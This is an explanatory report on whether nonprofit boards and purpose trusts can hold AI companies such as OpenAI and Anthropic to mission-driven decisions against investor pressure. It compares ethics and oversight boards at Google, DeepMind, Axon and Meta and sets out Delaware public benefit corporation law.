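# Independent boards at AI companies: can a nonprofit board enforce ethical decisions against investor returns?

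## Who makes the decisions in an AI company

Most artificial intelligence (AI) companies answer to shareholders with voting rights. OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, each have another body overseeing the business. A nonprofit appoints every director of OpenAI's for-profit company, while a trust whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic elects a majority of its directors. The founders meant each body to protect a mission, the public purpose in an organisation's founding documents. Both companies have also taken billions of dollars from investors who expect a return.

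### Stockholders, directors and executives

A company raises money by selling shares, and its stockholders elect a board of directors. The directors' strongest power is to appoint and dismiss the chief executive, who hires the people who run the business. In an AI company, executives normally decide how long to test a new model, what to charge for it and when to release it. Directors meet from time to time, approve the largest commitments and depend heavily on what executives bring to them.

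Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act loyally and carefully for the purpose or people they serve. A director could breach it by steering a contract to a relative's firm or by approving a merger without reading the terms. In an ordinary corporation, directors owe this duty to the corporation and its stockholders, and lawyers have long argued over how far they may favour anyone else, such as customers or the public. When Anthropic announced its trust, it set that argument aside and pointed to directors' incentives. Only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, and companies often pay directors in stock, so a director who wanted to put the public first would still need the stockholders' votes to keep the seat.

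### Votes and ownership

A share usually carries both a claim on the company's profits and a vote. Companies can separate the two by issuing different classes of share. Suppose a founder holds ten Class B shares with ten votes each, and investors hold ninety Class A shares with one vote each. The founder owns 10% of the company but casts 100 of the 190 votes, about 53%, which is enough to win any vote decided by simple majority. Mark Zuckerberg similarly owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes (Gioino, 2026).

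Share structures that give some investors weaker votes have become common. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, against about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Big investors have opposed the practice for years but still buy the shares. Ritter also found that technology companies listing with more than one class since 1980 outperformed similar stocks by some 19 percentage points in the three years after they went public. Weak voting rights do not by themselves deter investors, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to raise capital without giving investors control.

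A class of stock can also carry the right to fill particular board seats, and both OpenAI and Anthropic use this arrangement. The holder of this stock may own a small part of the company, or have no claim on its profits, and still choose who directs it.

### Nonprofits, public benefit corporations and purpose trusts

A nonprofit can charge for its services, pay salaries and accumulate wealth, but it has no owners to receive its profit. With no stockholders to elect them, the directors of many nonprofits choose their own successors. Directors owe their fiduciary duty to the organisation's purpose, and state attorneys general can intervene when a charity strays from it. A nonprofit can, however, own shares in a for-profit company. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, holds stock in OpenAI Group PBC and appoints that company's directors.

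A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of others affected, and a stated public benefit. Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, has offered the form since 2013, and companies that use it include Amalgamated Bank and the education platform Coursera. Anthropic is a Delaware PBC, and its founding certificate commits it to building and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit. The form lets directors weigh the public's interests but does not change who elects them. Anthropic said it went further than the PBC form because the form does not make directors accountable to the public.

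In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for the benefit of particular people, who can go to court if the trustees misuse it. A purpose trust serves a purpose instead. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT, or the Trust) is a purpose trust formed under a Delaware statute that allows trusts without beneficiaries, and it holds a special class of Anthropic stock. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), three of its outside lawyers, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trustees must use their powers to see that the company combines profit with its mission and with the interests of the people its conduct affects. Because there are no beneficiaries to sue, the trust agreement lets the company enforce the trust, along with groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough.

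### Why the founders wanted a body outside the investors' control

OpenAI's founders initially avoided investor pressure by having no investors. In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2015) described a nonprofit that would pursue the benefit of humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and build value for everyone rather than for shareholders. The founders thought human-level AI might arrive with little warning, and they wanted a leading laboratory that could then put a good outcome for all ahead of its own interest.

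Anthropic's founders made an economic argument for having directors who answer to somebody besides investors. A company's customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with it for prices and terms that reflect how those dealings affect them. The general public has no contract with the company and no way to charge it for harm. Economists call such uncompensated effects externalities, and factory pollution is the usual example. Anthropic reasoned that ordinary corporate governance serves outsiders worse as externalities grow, and that AI might produce larger ones than any earlier technology, up to "fundamental threats to humanity", before law and custom could catch up.

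Anthropic limited the claim in the same announcement. It expected public benefit and commercial success to agree in most daily decisions, and it did not expect the Trust to intervene in ordinary commercial strategy. The Trust was there for extreme events, for instance to make sure that executives tested a model carefully for catastrophic risks instead of racing to be first to market. Morley and colleagues report that the founders also believe Anthropic can lead on safety only if it leads in technology and sales. That belief may well have some merit, but it allows almost any profitable decision to count as serving the mission, which makes conflicts between profit and mission harder to recognise from inside the company.

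### Why they took investors' money anyway

OpenAI came to need far more money for computing than its donors had given. Its founding donors committed $1 billion in 2015, and OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the first few years. *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that the nonprofit ultimately received $137 million in cash, plus credits and discounts from cloud computing companies. By 2019, OpenAI's researchers had concluded that the most capable systems would keep needing more computing power. The company estimated that building artificial general intelligence (AGI), its term for systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, would cost on the order of $10 billion, about seventy times the cash donors had given.

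The estimate did not last. In May 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to employees that making its services broadly available required hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually require trillions. Anthropic's finances are on the same scale. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts $141 billion raised and roughly $800 billion in computing commitments. No charity raises such sums from donations. A developer that wants to stay among the leaders therefore needs investors, and it will need them again in the next funding round, which gives them influence whatever the voting rules are.

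### OpenAI from 2015 to 2025

OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in March 2019 as what OpenAI (2019) called a "capped-profit" company. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the new company. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake, and only members without one could vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Investors and employees signed agreements that the mission came first, even if they lost their whole stake. The arm raised over $100 million in its first round and then $1 billion from Microsoft.

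In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, but he returned within days. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that would run and control the business, while the nonprofit would hold shares and pursue charitable work in fields such as health care and education. OpenAI said that investors at this scale wanted conventional stock and a less unusual structure. It also complained that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission, though in 2019 it had presented much the same feature as a protection.

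Former employees and charities asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block OpenAI's plan to end nonprofit control. On May 5, 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI (2025) announced in *Evolving OpenAI's structure* that the nonprofit would stay in control. *OpenAI's CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control* (O'Brien and Beaty, 2025) reported that Altman conceded money would "maybe be easier" to raise for a fully normal company, but still expected a large investment from the Japanese group SoftBank.

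OpenAI's restructuring took effect on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the for-profit arm became OpenAI Group PBC. The two attorneys general let the change go ahead on terms that give the nonprofit's board the sole power to appoint the for-profit company's directors, and the power to remove them (OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General, 2025). The Foundation therefore chooses the entire board, although it held only 26% of the stock at the closing, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

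The restructure also benefited investors by removing the caps on profit, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* points out. Every holder, including the Foundation, now has ordinary stock that rises with the company's value. The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion at the time. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's chair, Taylor (2025), presented the link between the Foundation's wealth and the company's success as a strength, because the Foundation can give away more when the company does better. But a decision to hold back a profitable product would also reduce the value of the Foundation's stake.

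### Anthropic from 2021 to the Trust

Dario and Daniela Amodei, siblings who had both worked at OpenAI, founded Anthropic in 2021 with five others. The documents for the company's first large funding round that year already provided for an outside body, the "Long-Term Benefit Committee", which would elect its first director in 2023. Anthropic and its lawyers looked for weaknesses in the design until 2023, when the committee became the Trust.

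The Trust began with the right to elect one of five directors, rising to two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic called it an experiment that it was "not yet ready" to hold out as an example. By October 26, 2026, when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, the Trust could elect and remove a majority of the board through stock that has no claim on profits. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for that sale, also provides for a single share that will give the co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. The trustees' power over Anthropic is less direct than the Foundation's over OpenAI Group in one respect, because they elect only part of the board, but their stock gives them no reason to prefer a higher share price.

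### Developers with no such body

Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls the company. Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026), a notice to stockholders, reports that in October 2026 seven of his holding companies, which together held 56.1% of the votes, approved a change to the company's charter by written consent. A committee of independent directors had recommended the change, but the other stockholders could not have voted it down. The new charter creates a class of non-voting stock, which Meta can sell to raise capital without diluting anyone's control.

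Elon Musk's xAI registered in Nevada in 2023 as a public benefit corporation, a legal form that includes a public purpose. It gave up the status in May 2024 without having delivered the annual reports on its social and environmental impact, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which drew on CNBC's reporting. The change attracted so little notice that OpenAI and O'Brien and Beaty still listed xAI as a public benefit corporation a year later. Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). SpaceX is a Texas corporation. Musk controls its Class B shares, which carry ten votes each and elect a majority of the board under the terms in SpaceX's *Form S-1* (2026).

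Alphabet, the parent of Google, also has founders with extra votes. Tian (2026), in *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, writes that they used that power to fund decade-long bets that paid off, but that similar shares at many other companies let failing leaders keep their jobs. Founder control frees a company from impatient investors, and a founder with a conscience could use it to turn down money. But nobody with a duty to the public can require the founder to do so, and a cautious decision might lower the value of the founder's own stock.

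### What it means to enforce a decision

The legal forms determine who may choose the directors, but not what the directors will do or what happens to them afterwards. After OpenAI's restructuring, Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed the company's original plan, suggested that how OpenAI implemented the new structure might matter more than the legal outcome.

A board enforces an ethical decision if it can make the company forgo money it would otherwise pursue, and the decision holds. Suppose a developer has finished a model that would earn several billion dollars in its first year, and the directors conclude that releasing it would endanger the public. If the chief executive had already decided to wait, for fear of lawsuits or lost customers, then waiting also served the company's profits and the directors enforced nothing. If the directors advise a delay and the executives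 release the model anyway, the board lacked the power to stop them. If the directors order a delay, but investors and staff force them out and the model goes on sale a month later, the decision did not hold. An override is a binding board decision that stops or changes something the company would otherwise have done for profit. The question is whether a nonprofit board, or a trust with no financial stake, can make an override hold against investors whose money the company still needs.

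## Telling an independent board from one the company controls

A board can hold a company to an unprofitable decision only if the company cannot dissolve the board or remove members who vote against its wishes. Several technology companies have set up outside bodies to advise or rule on ethics while keeping one or both of those powers. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) uses the term "ethics board" for any collective body meant to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour. Such a board is usually separate from the board of directors and has none of its legal powers, but you can tell who controls either one by asking the same questions.

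### Six questions about control

Three signs of whether a company controls a board are who appoints its members, who can remove them and who pays them. A company that appoints the members can pick people who already agree with it, so it never has to give them instructions. If it can also remove them, a member who expects to lose the seat over an unpopular vote has a reason to vote the other way. Members' fees matter, but the board's budget probably matters more, since a board without its own staff has to take management's word for most things.

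A board's independence depends partly on who decides what its members see, whether their decisions bind the company, and who can change the board's rules or dissolve it. Members cannot object to a product they have never heard of, and a company can also bury a warning in a long document or send it the night before a meeting. If their decisions are not binding, members can only persuade, publish or resign. Whoever can change the rules or dissolve the board can also take away its other powers.

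If the answer to just one of the six questions is wrong, the company may still control the board. Suppose an AI developer gives a five-member safety board a contractual veto over new models. It funds the board ten years in advance and gives it access to every test result, but the chief executive can replace any member at a month's notice. The board votes three to two to block a release. The chief executive replaces one of the three, the new board votes three to two to allow it, and the model goes on sale a month late, even though the board had a real veto throughout. After that, members would know they could lose their seats for voting against the company, and the chief executive might never have to replace another.

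How much a company's power over a board threatens the board's independence depends largely on when the company can use it. If a company chooses the first members but they then serve fixed terms and choose their own successors, its influence fades. Powers to remove members or dissolve the board are far more dangerous because the company can use them after it learns how the board will vote, so the rules on these powers deserve the closest reading.

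### Independent of whom?

People usually call a director independent if the director is independent of management, meaning they don't work for the chief executive or depend on the chief executive for income. Such a director may still have ties to investors. For example, a partner in a venture fund that owns a fifth of an AI developer may be willing to dismiss its chief executive, but has a strong financial reason to want the next model on sale.

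A body that exists to protect a mission can also have a financial interest. If delaying a model cut OpenAI Group's value by 5%, the OpenAI Foundation's $130 billion stake would shrink by $6.5 billion that it could have given away, even if none of its directors owned shares. Anthropic's Trust faces no such loss. The OpenAI Foundation's board largely overlaps with OpenAI Group's.

Stock exchanges define an independent director mainly by the director's distance from management. The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq both require most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. Both exclude anyone who, in the past three years, worked for the company or received more than $120,000 from it in any twelve-month period for anything other than board service. Further tests cover family ties and executive jobs at firms that do substantial business with the company. Owning stock does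 not disqualify anyone. The New York exchange's commentary says that even a large holding is no bar by itself, because the exchange's concern is independence from management. The rules for audit committees, which oversee a company's accounts, also exclude anyone who controls the company.

The venture partner could therefore count as an independent director under these rules, and so could a director chosen by a controlling stockholder. Mark Zuckerberg has enough votes to elect Meta's whole board, and the directors he elects can still qualify as independent. Exchanges also don't require a company with a controlling stockholder to have an independent majority. When a prospectus describes most of a board as independent, readers can learn from this that most directors are not on the payroll, but they learn very little about whether those directors would turn down money.

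### Google and DeepMind

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on March 26, 2019 and ended it on April 4. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) named eight members, including the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, a philosopher and a former deputy secretary of state. The council was to meet four times that year and discuss matters such as facial recognition. Thousands of employees signed an open letter against one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigrants, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism*. Acquisti resigned. Appointing a drone company's chief executive also revived worries about military uses of AI, according to AFP's *Google disbands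 artificial intelligence ethics board* (2019).

The council never tried to stop Google from making a sale, so we can't tell from its end how Google would have treated unwelcome advice. Staff objected to Google's choice of members, and Google responded by abolishing the council, which it was free to do. If somebody else had appointed the members, Google might have had to keep them.

The founders of DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, wanted much more than an advisory council. When they sold the company to Google in 2014, Google promised them an ethics board but never published the names of its members. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder, describes in his book *The Coming Wave* (2023) a later plan to turn DeepMind into a "global interest company", with trustees separate from the directors who ran the business. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks and that a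 board drawn mostly from Google's senior executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

DeepMind's founders had the most bargaining power before the sale. Afterwards they were asking an owner to give up control, and they had little to offer in return. Anthropic's founders provided for an outside body before most of their investors joined, which may be the more useful precedent for anyone starting a company.

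### Axon's ethics board

Axon makes Taser stun guns and most of the body cameras that American police wear. In 2018 it set up an AI ethics board of academics, lawyers, technologists and former police chiefs. The board's *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) describes its terms in unusual detail. Axon picked the first members, who then suggested new ones for the existing board to ratify. Axon paid each member $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 for each of two annual meetings. The members signed limited confidentiality agreements, sent written questions to engineers and, by their own account, received all the information they asked for. They had no power to approve products, but Axon promised in writing to discuss ethically risky ones with them before launch.

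The arrangement worked for a time. In 2019 the board concluded that face recognition was too unreliable to justify putting it on body cameras, and Axon left it off. Board members later also took credit for the withdrawal of a tool that collected data from social media. It is less clear how much money Axon gave up. Face recognition made more errors on women and people of color, and public anger was pushing larger technology companies to stop selling it to police, so a cautious company might have waited even without a board.

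A proposal to arm a drone with a Taser tested the board. The members had studied the idea for more than a year, and in May 2022 they voted eight to four against even a narrow pilot, in which police would use the drone only where they might otherwise fire a gun. On June 2, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones for schools and other public places. The board had never evaluated that use, according to the Policing Project's *Report on Axon's Project ION*. The board's chair, the law professor Barry Friedman, had begged Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, not to announce the plan without consulting the members.

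Smith defended the announcement as a contribution to public debate. Friedman called it "really just jumping over the head of the board" (Fronteras Desk, *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*). Nine of the 12 members resigned on June 6. They wrote in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) that they had always known they were "advisory only" and had seen Axon reject their advice before, but that this went further than they could accept.

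The resignations had some effect. Axon paused the project on June 5, after reporters had already heard about the planned resignations, and cited "feedback" (Dastin and Dave, 2022, *Axon halts Taser drone work*). Outside critics had also attacked the plan, so the resignations do not fully explain the pause. A board can also resign only once, and The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) found that Axon had since removed the board's reports from its website and was still exploring armed drones. In July 2023 Axon bought a Belgian company that makes drones for military and police use. An Axon executive vice president headed its new advisory council, which Axon also describes as independent. Axon had not shipped an armed drone by its 2022–2023 annual report.

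The decision on face recognition did not last either. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that check faces against a watch list of about 7,000 people, the Associated Press reported. Smith called the trial early-stage research and said the technology had become much more accurate. Friedman wanted Axon to publish its evaluations. Smith may be right, and a good board might have changed its mind, but the members who had set the original conditions were no longer there to judge whether Axon had met them.

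### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, is much better protected. Meta funds a purpose trust, which funds a separate company that contracts with the board's members. Schuett and colleagues put the annual budget at $20 million and report that Meta provides funding several years ahead, which makes it harder for Meta to punish a particular ruling. Meta appoints the trustees, and the trustees appoint the members, though a committee of the board selects new candidates. Members serve three-year terms that the trustees can renew twice. Under the board's charter, the trustees may not remove a member over a content decision.

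Meta must follow the Oversight Board's rulings on whether to restore or take down a post, but the board can only make recommendations on policy. It has made more than 300 since January 2021. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* counts 74% of them as implemented or in progress, using a method that requires Meta to supply proof. That is a respectable record for an adviser, but the figure combines finished and unfinished work and counts a small clarification the same as a major reform.

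On January 7, 2025, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosen its rules on hate speech. The Oversight Board's co-chairs at first welcomed the new approach to fact-checking, in Aswad, McConnell and colleagues' *Oversight Board to Engage with Meta on its Fact-Checking Replacement*. But Meta had not consulted the board about the hate-speech rules, and days later co-chair Michael McConnell, a Stanford law professor, told an interviewer that the change "came as a surprise to us", according to Hetzner (2025), in *Meta’s oversight board blindsided by Mark Zuckerberg’s decision*. Zuckerberg had justified creating the board by saying that Facebook should not make so many important decisions about speech and safety alone, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta’s new hate speech policies*.

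In April 2025 the Oversight Board published rulings in 11 cases and overturned Meta's decisions to leave up three posts supporting riots in Britain and two attacking migrants. In *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*, the board criticised the January changes as hasty and a departure from regular procedure, and asked Meta to assess their effect on human rights. But it could not suspend them, and Meta can rewrite the rules the board applies. The board's binding power covers only individual posts, which cost Meta almost nothing to take down or restore, so even if Meta complied with every ruling, that would not show that the board could stop something lucrative.

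The table compares only bodies that existed. DeepMind's column describes the review board Google chose in 2021 because the independent structure was never created.

| | Google's council, 2019 | DeepMind's review board, 2021 | Axon's ethics board, 2018–2022 | Meta's Oversight Board, from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints members? | Google | Google | Axon at first; later the board suggested and ratified new members | Trustees whom Meta appoints; the board selects candidates |
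| Who can remove them? | Google | Google | Axon; it published no protection for members | The trustees, but not over a content decision |
| Who pays them? | Google announced no terms | Google, as their employer | Axon, up to $15,000 a year each | Meta, through a trust it funds years ahead |
| Who decides what they see? | Google | Google | Axon, with a written promise to consult | Meta, beyond what is public |
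| Do decisions bind? | No | Only if Google's management accepts them | No | Yes on individual posts, no on policy |
| Who can change the rules or end it? | Google | Google | Axon | Meta writes the content policies and supplies the money |
| Outcome | Google ended it after nine days | It replaced the independence DeepMind had sought | Nine of 12 members resigned | Meta changed its hate-speech rules without consulting it |

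### Designs for an ethics board

Schuett and colleagues wrote their paper after the failures at Google and Axon, as a guide for AI companies that wanted to do better. They divide the design of a board into five choices: its responsibilities, its legal structure, its membership, how it makes decisions and whether they are binding, and its resources. Its responsibilities might include reviewing model releases or protecting whistleblowers. To keep the board independent, they suggest that a formation committee choose the first members and that the board choose later ones. Members should be removed only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as a breach of the code of conduct, and never for disagreeing over substance. The board should receive its money indirectly, and members should check what management tells them against other sources.

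Rules that look like formalities can determine what a board is able to do. A board that can meet only when the company asks cannot respond to an emergency, and one that needs a very large majority to make decisions will tend not to act.

The paper's most important distinction is between internal and external boards. An internal board is part of the company, which controls its structure and members and can disband it. An external board is a separate legal entity, and a contract can make its decisions binding. But according to Schuett and colleagues, the worst legal consequence of ignoring such a decision is liability for breach of contract. A company that expects to earn $3 billion from a model and pay $100 million in damages could ignore the board and still expect to come out $2.9 billion ahead. They also expect few companies to accept a strong external board, because doing so would mean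 giving up power.

At the end, the paper raises the possibility of letting an ethics board appoint one or more of the company's directors. Anthropic's Trust has a version of this power. The Trust does not need to sue over a broken contract, because directors can give orders to the company's executives.

Other proposals aim to give directors better information. In another paper, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett argued that each leading developer should have a team that tests its risk management and reports to the board rather than to management. Miles Brundage, one of the nine members who resigned from Axon's board, later founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies. Either kind of audit would make it harder for executives to keep information from directors, but it would stop a release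 only if the directors acted on the findings.

### The case for a board the company controls

A company can have legitimate reasons to keep an ethics board internal, or at least under its close control. Insiders know whom to ask and how the organisation really works, while outsiders depend on what the company sends them. Executives may speak more freely to people they trust. An internal board can answer in days and include engineers. A weak board may also be better than none, and a company is more likely to create a weak board than a strong one.

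Axon's experience supports part of this. Members of its ethics board found that they had the most influence at the earliest stage of development, before changes became too expensive. They believed they had changed both which products Axon built and how it built them. An adviser who talks a company out of a bad idea before anyone has forecast the revenue doesn't need to override a decision later. DeepMind also had an internal committee, which Schuett and colleagues credit with a key role in how the laboratory released AlphaFold, its protein structure prediction system. But that release was also a scientific success, so it is poor evidence that the committee could have blocked a release.

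The argument about speed is stronger. Meta's board ruled on posts from the British riots more than eight months after the riots ended. An AI developer may release several models in that time, so a safety board working at that pace would be judging products already in use.

A board's expertise did not depend on company control in any of these cases. Google and Axon both recruited distinguished outsiders, and Meta's board has members from many countries and professions. Company control did not guarantee access either, because Axon and Meta each chose what to share with their boards. Axon's members could question its engineers for four years, but they had no say in the announcement that mattered most to them. Meta's far more independent board got no warning of the new hate-speech rules. Google's council did not last long enough to benefit from access.

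A board's design can combine the knowledge of insiders with the independence of outsiders. Employees can investigate and advise, while outsiders whom the company cannot remove make the decision and have an enforceable right to see documents by a fixed date. Axon had promised its board a discussion before launch, and when it broke that promise, the members could only resign.

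## Writing a legal duty that puts the mission before returns

Directors may still put investor returns before the mission even if the company cannot remove them. Their fiduciary duty affects whether they are allowed, or required, to forgo returns for the mission. Four versions of this duty matter for AI companies: those of an ordinary corporate director, a public benefit corporation (PBC) director, a nonprofit director and the trustee of a purpose trust.

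### Four fiduciary duties

A director of an ordinary Delaware corporation must try to maximise its long-term value for stockholders, and may help anyone else only as a means to that end. Nathan Cook, a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, restated the rule in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (2026). A director may therefore delay an AI model because a disaster would bring lawsuits and drive customers away, but breaches the duty by delaying it only to protect strangers while expecting that stockholders will never recover the money lost.

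But such a director would seldom lose in court. Under the business judgment rule, judges do not second-guess decisions that directors make with care and without a conflict of interest, and a competent lawyer can justify almost any cautious decision as good for the company's reputation. The duty probably matters more in the boardroom, when directors ask their lawyers whether they may refuse a large sum and learn that they need a business reason.

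A director of a public benefit corporation (PBC) must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct and the public benefit named in its charter. The director may therefore openly give up profit for the public's sake, but the law does not require giving up any particular amount.

A nonprofit director's duty is to the charity's purpose, so the director may pursue revenue that pays for the mission but must refuse revenue that would defeat it. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the OpenAI Foundation's directors must act to further the mission, and they owe duties to the public as the nonprofit's beneficiaries.

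A purpose trustee must carry out the purpose set in the trust agreement, so whether the mission comes before returns depends on how that agreement is written. An agreement could require trustees to put safety above everything else. Anthropic's trustees have a milder instruction that includes profit alongside the mission. They may favour caution, but the agreement also allows them to give profit some weight.

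| | Whom or what the duty serves | Place of profit | Giving up profit for the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Delaware director | The corporation and its stockholders | The goal | Forbidden as an end in itself, though courts rarely check |
| PBC director | The corporation and its stockholders | One of three interests to balance | Allowed |
| Nonprofit director | The charity's purpose | A means to the purpose | Required when the purpose demands it |
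| Purpose trustee | The trust's purpose | Whatever the trust agreement provides | Depends on the agreement; Anthropic's allows it |

OpenAI's nonprofit and Anthropic's trustees each choose directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC). Those directors are bound by the PBC duty unless the company's charter changes it.

### Delaware's rules for public benefit corporations

The PBC duty comes from Delaware's corporation law. Section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires the charter to name at least one specific public benefit, which can be a good effect on people or communities or the reduction of a bad one. Founders choose the wording, and vague wording gives directors little to weigh. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI changed the mission statement in its tax filings six times in nine years and dropped every reference to safety from the latest. A director can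 interpret a promise to benefit all of humanity as support for safety or speed equally well.

Section 365(a) requires the board to balance stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the charter. It does not weight or rank the three, or set a minimum for any of them.

Section 365(b) limits this duty in two ways. Directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit, so members of the public cannot sue Anthropic's directors for breaking its charter's promise to benefit humanity. The section also protects a director's balancing decision if the director was informed, had no conflict of interest and did not choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp.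 Fiduciary Duties*, describe this protection as a business judgment rule written into statute.

Section 365(c) deals mainly with directors' personal liability. A Delaware company may exempt its directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under 365(c), a director without a conflict who fails to balance the three interests has not acted disloyally or in bad faith, and owning the company's stock does not by itself create a conflict. A director with $50 million in shares can therefore vote for an early release and still count as disinterested. But the section allows a different rule in the charter, so founders could write that ignoring the public benefit is a breach of loyalty. That would expose directors to damages and might make good directors harder to recruit.

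Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance, and section 367 requires them to hold at least 2% of the shares between them. At OpenAI's value when it restructured, 2% was worth about $10 billion, so only very large investors could sue a private company of that size. If a company lists its shares on a national exchange, the plaintiffs need only 2% or $2 million of stock, whichever is less. A few former employees could pool that much. Going public would therefore let smaller stockholders who care about the mission sue, although section 365(b) would still make the case hard to win.

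Two other rules weaken the form. Section 366 requires a company to report on its public benefit only every two years, and only to stockholders, unless its charter or bylaws require more. And since 2020, a company has been able to stop being a PBC without a supermajority vote of its stockholders, according to the law firm Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026).

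### The Drakes Landing ruling

Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* counts nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs that trade on public markets or plan to, but courts have rarely ruled on what duties their directors owe. Cook's decision of July 29, 2026 is the first written ruling on a PBC board handing over control of the company.

MPower Financing, which lends to international students, needed $17 million in cash by the end of January 2025 to meet the terms of its debt. Two investment funds already held about $109 million of that debt and a quarter of the stock. They offered $20 million in a deal that would also let them convert the old debt into shares at a price eventually set at $2.25, compared with $15.50 in MPower's 2021 funding round. Converting the debt would raise their stake to nearly 85%. Three independent directors hired advisers, looked for better offers and approved the deal,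 although stockholders with more than half the shares had objected and asked for a vote.

Directors of an ordinary corporation who sell control must seek the best price reasonably available under the *Revlon* rule, named after a 1986 case. Cook held that the rule cannot bind PBC directors, because the statute orders them to weigh other interests against price. He then dismissed the lawsuit under section 365(b). The stockholders had conceded that the three directors were independent, and they complained only about the search for a better deal. Cook reasoned that to show PBC directors were uninformed, plaintiffs must allege that the directors failed to learn about all three interests, and these plaintiffs had alleged nothing about students or the public benefit. The directors also had not wasted the company's assets, which would have required MPower to get essentially nothing in return.

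As Cooley points out, the directors won because the plaintiffs never properly alleged a failure to balance. The directors never had to prove that they had considered students at all.

### Weighing the three interests

Suppose a PBC has finished a model, and its directors must choose between releasing it now and testing it for six more months. They score each option from 0 to 10 on each of the three interests, then combine the scores twice, first with equal weights and then with 20% on the stockholders' interest and 40% on each of the other two.

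| | Stockholders' money | People affected | Stated public benefit | Equal weights | 20/40/40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 9 | 4 | 5 | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| Test for six months | 3 | 7 | 7 | 5.7 | 6.2 |

The directors release the model if they weight the three interests equally, and wait if they use 20/40/40. A court would probably accept either decision. The statute prescribes no weights, so a stockholder who lost money through the delay would have to show that the directors had a conflict, failed to inform themselves or did something no sensible person would approve. So would a stockholder who thought the release reckless. The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) wrote after the ruling that PBC directors "can and must balance" the three interests, but directors only have to do the weighing and can decide the result themselves.

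Directors could probably give the mission 90% of the weight, and 5% each to stockholders' returns and the interests of others the company affects, if they had read the safety results and had no conflict of interest. Giving the mission all the weight would break section 365(a), but no well-advised board would write that down, so a plaintiff would have to infer it from the minutes.

The prediction is less certain when a company sells control of itself. Cook left open whether judges should then apply a stricter test than the business judgment rule and ask if the directors' balancing fell outside the range of reasonableness. Delaware's Supreme Court could also read the statute differently.

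### OpenAI's mission-only clause

OpenAI Group's charter replaces the balance on safety and security issues, where directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests or any other interest. The attorneys general of California and Delaware made this a condition of the restructuring. According to the California Attorney General's memorandum, the clause relies on section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, which lets a charter vary the board's usual authority.

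Under the clause, the directors in the example above would ignore the first two columns. They would compare 5 with 7 on the public benefit and keep testing, whatever the cost to stockholders.

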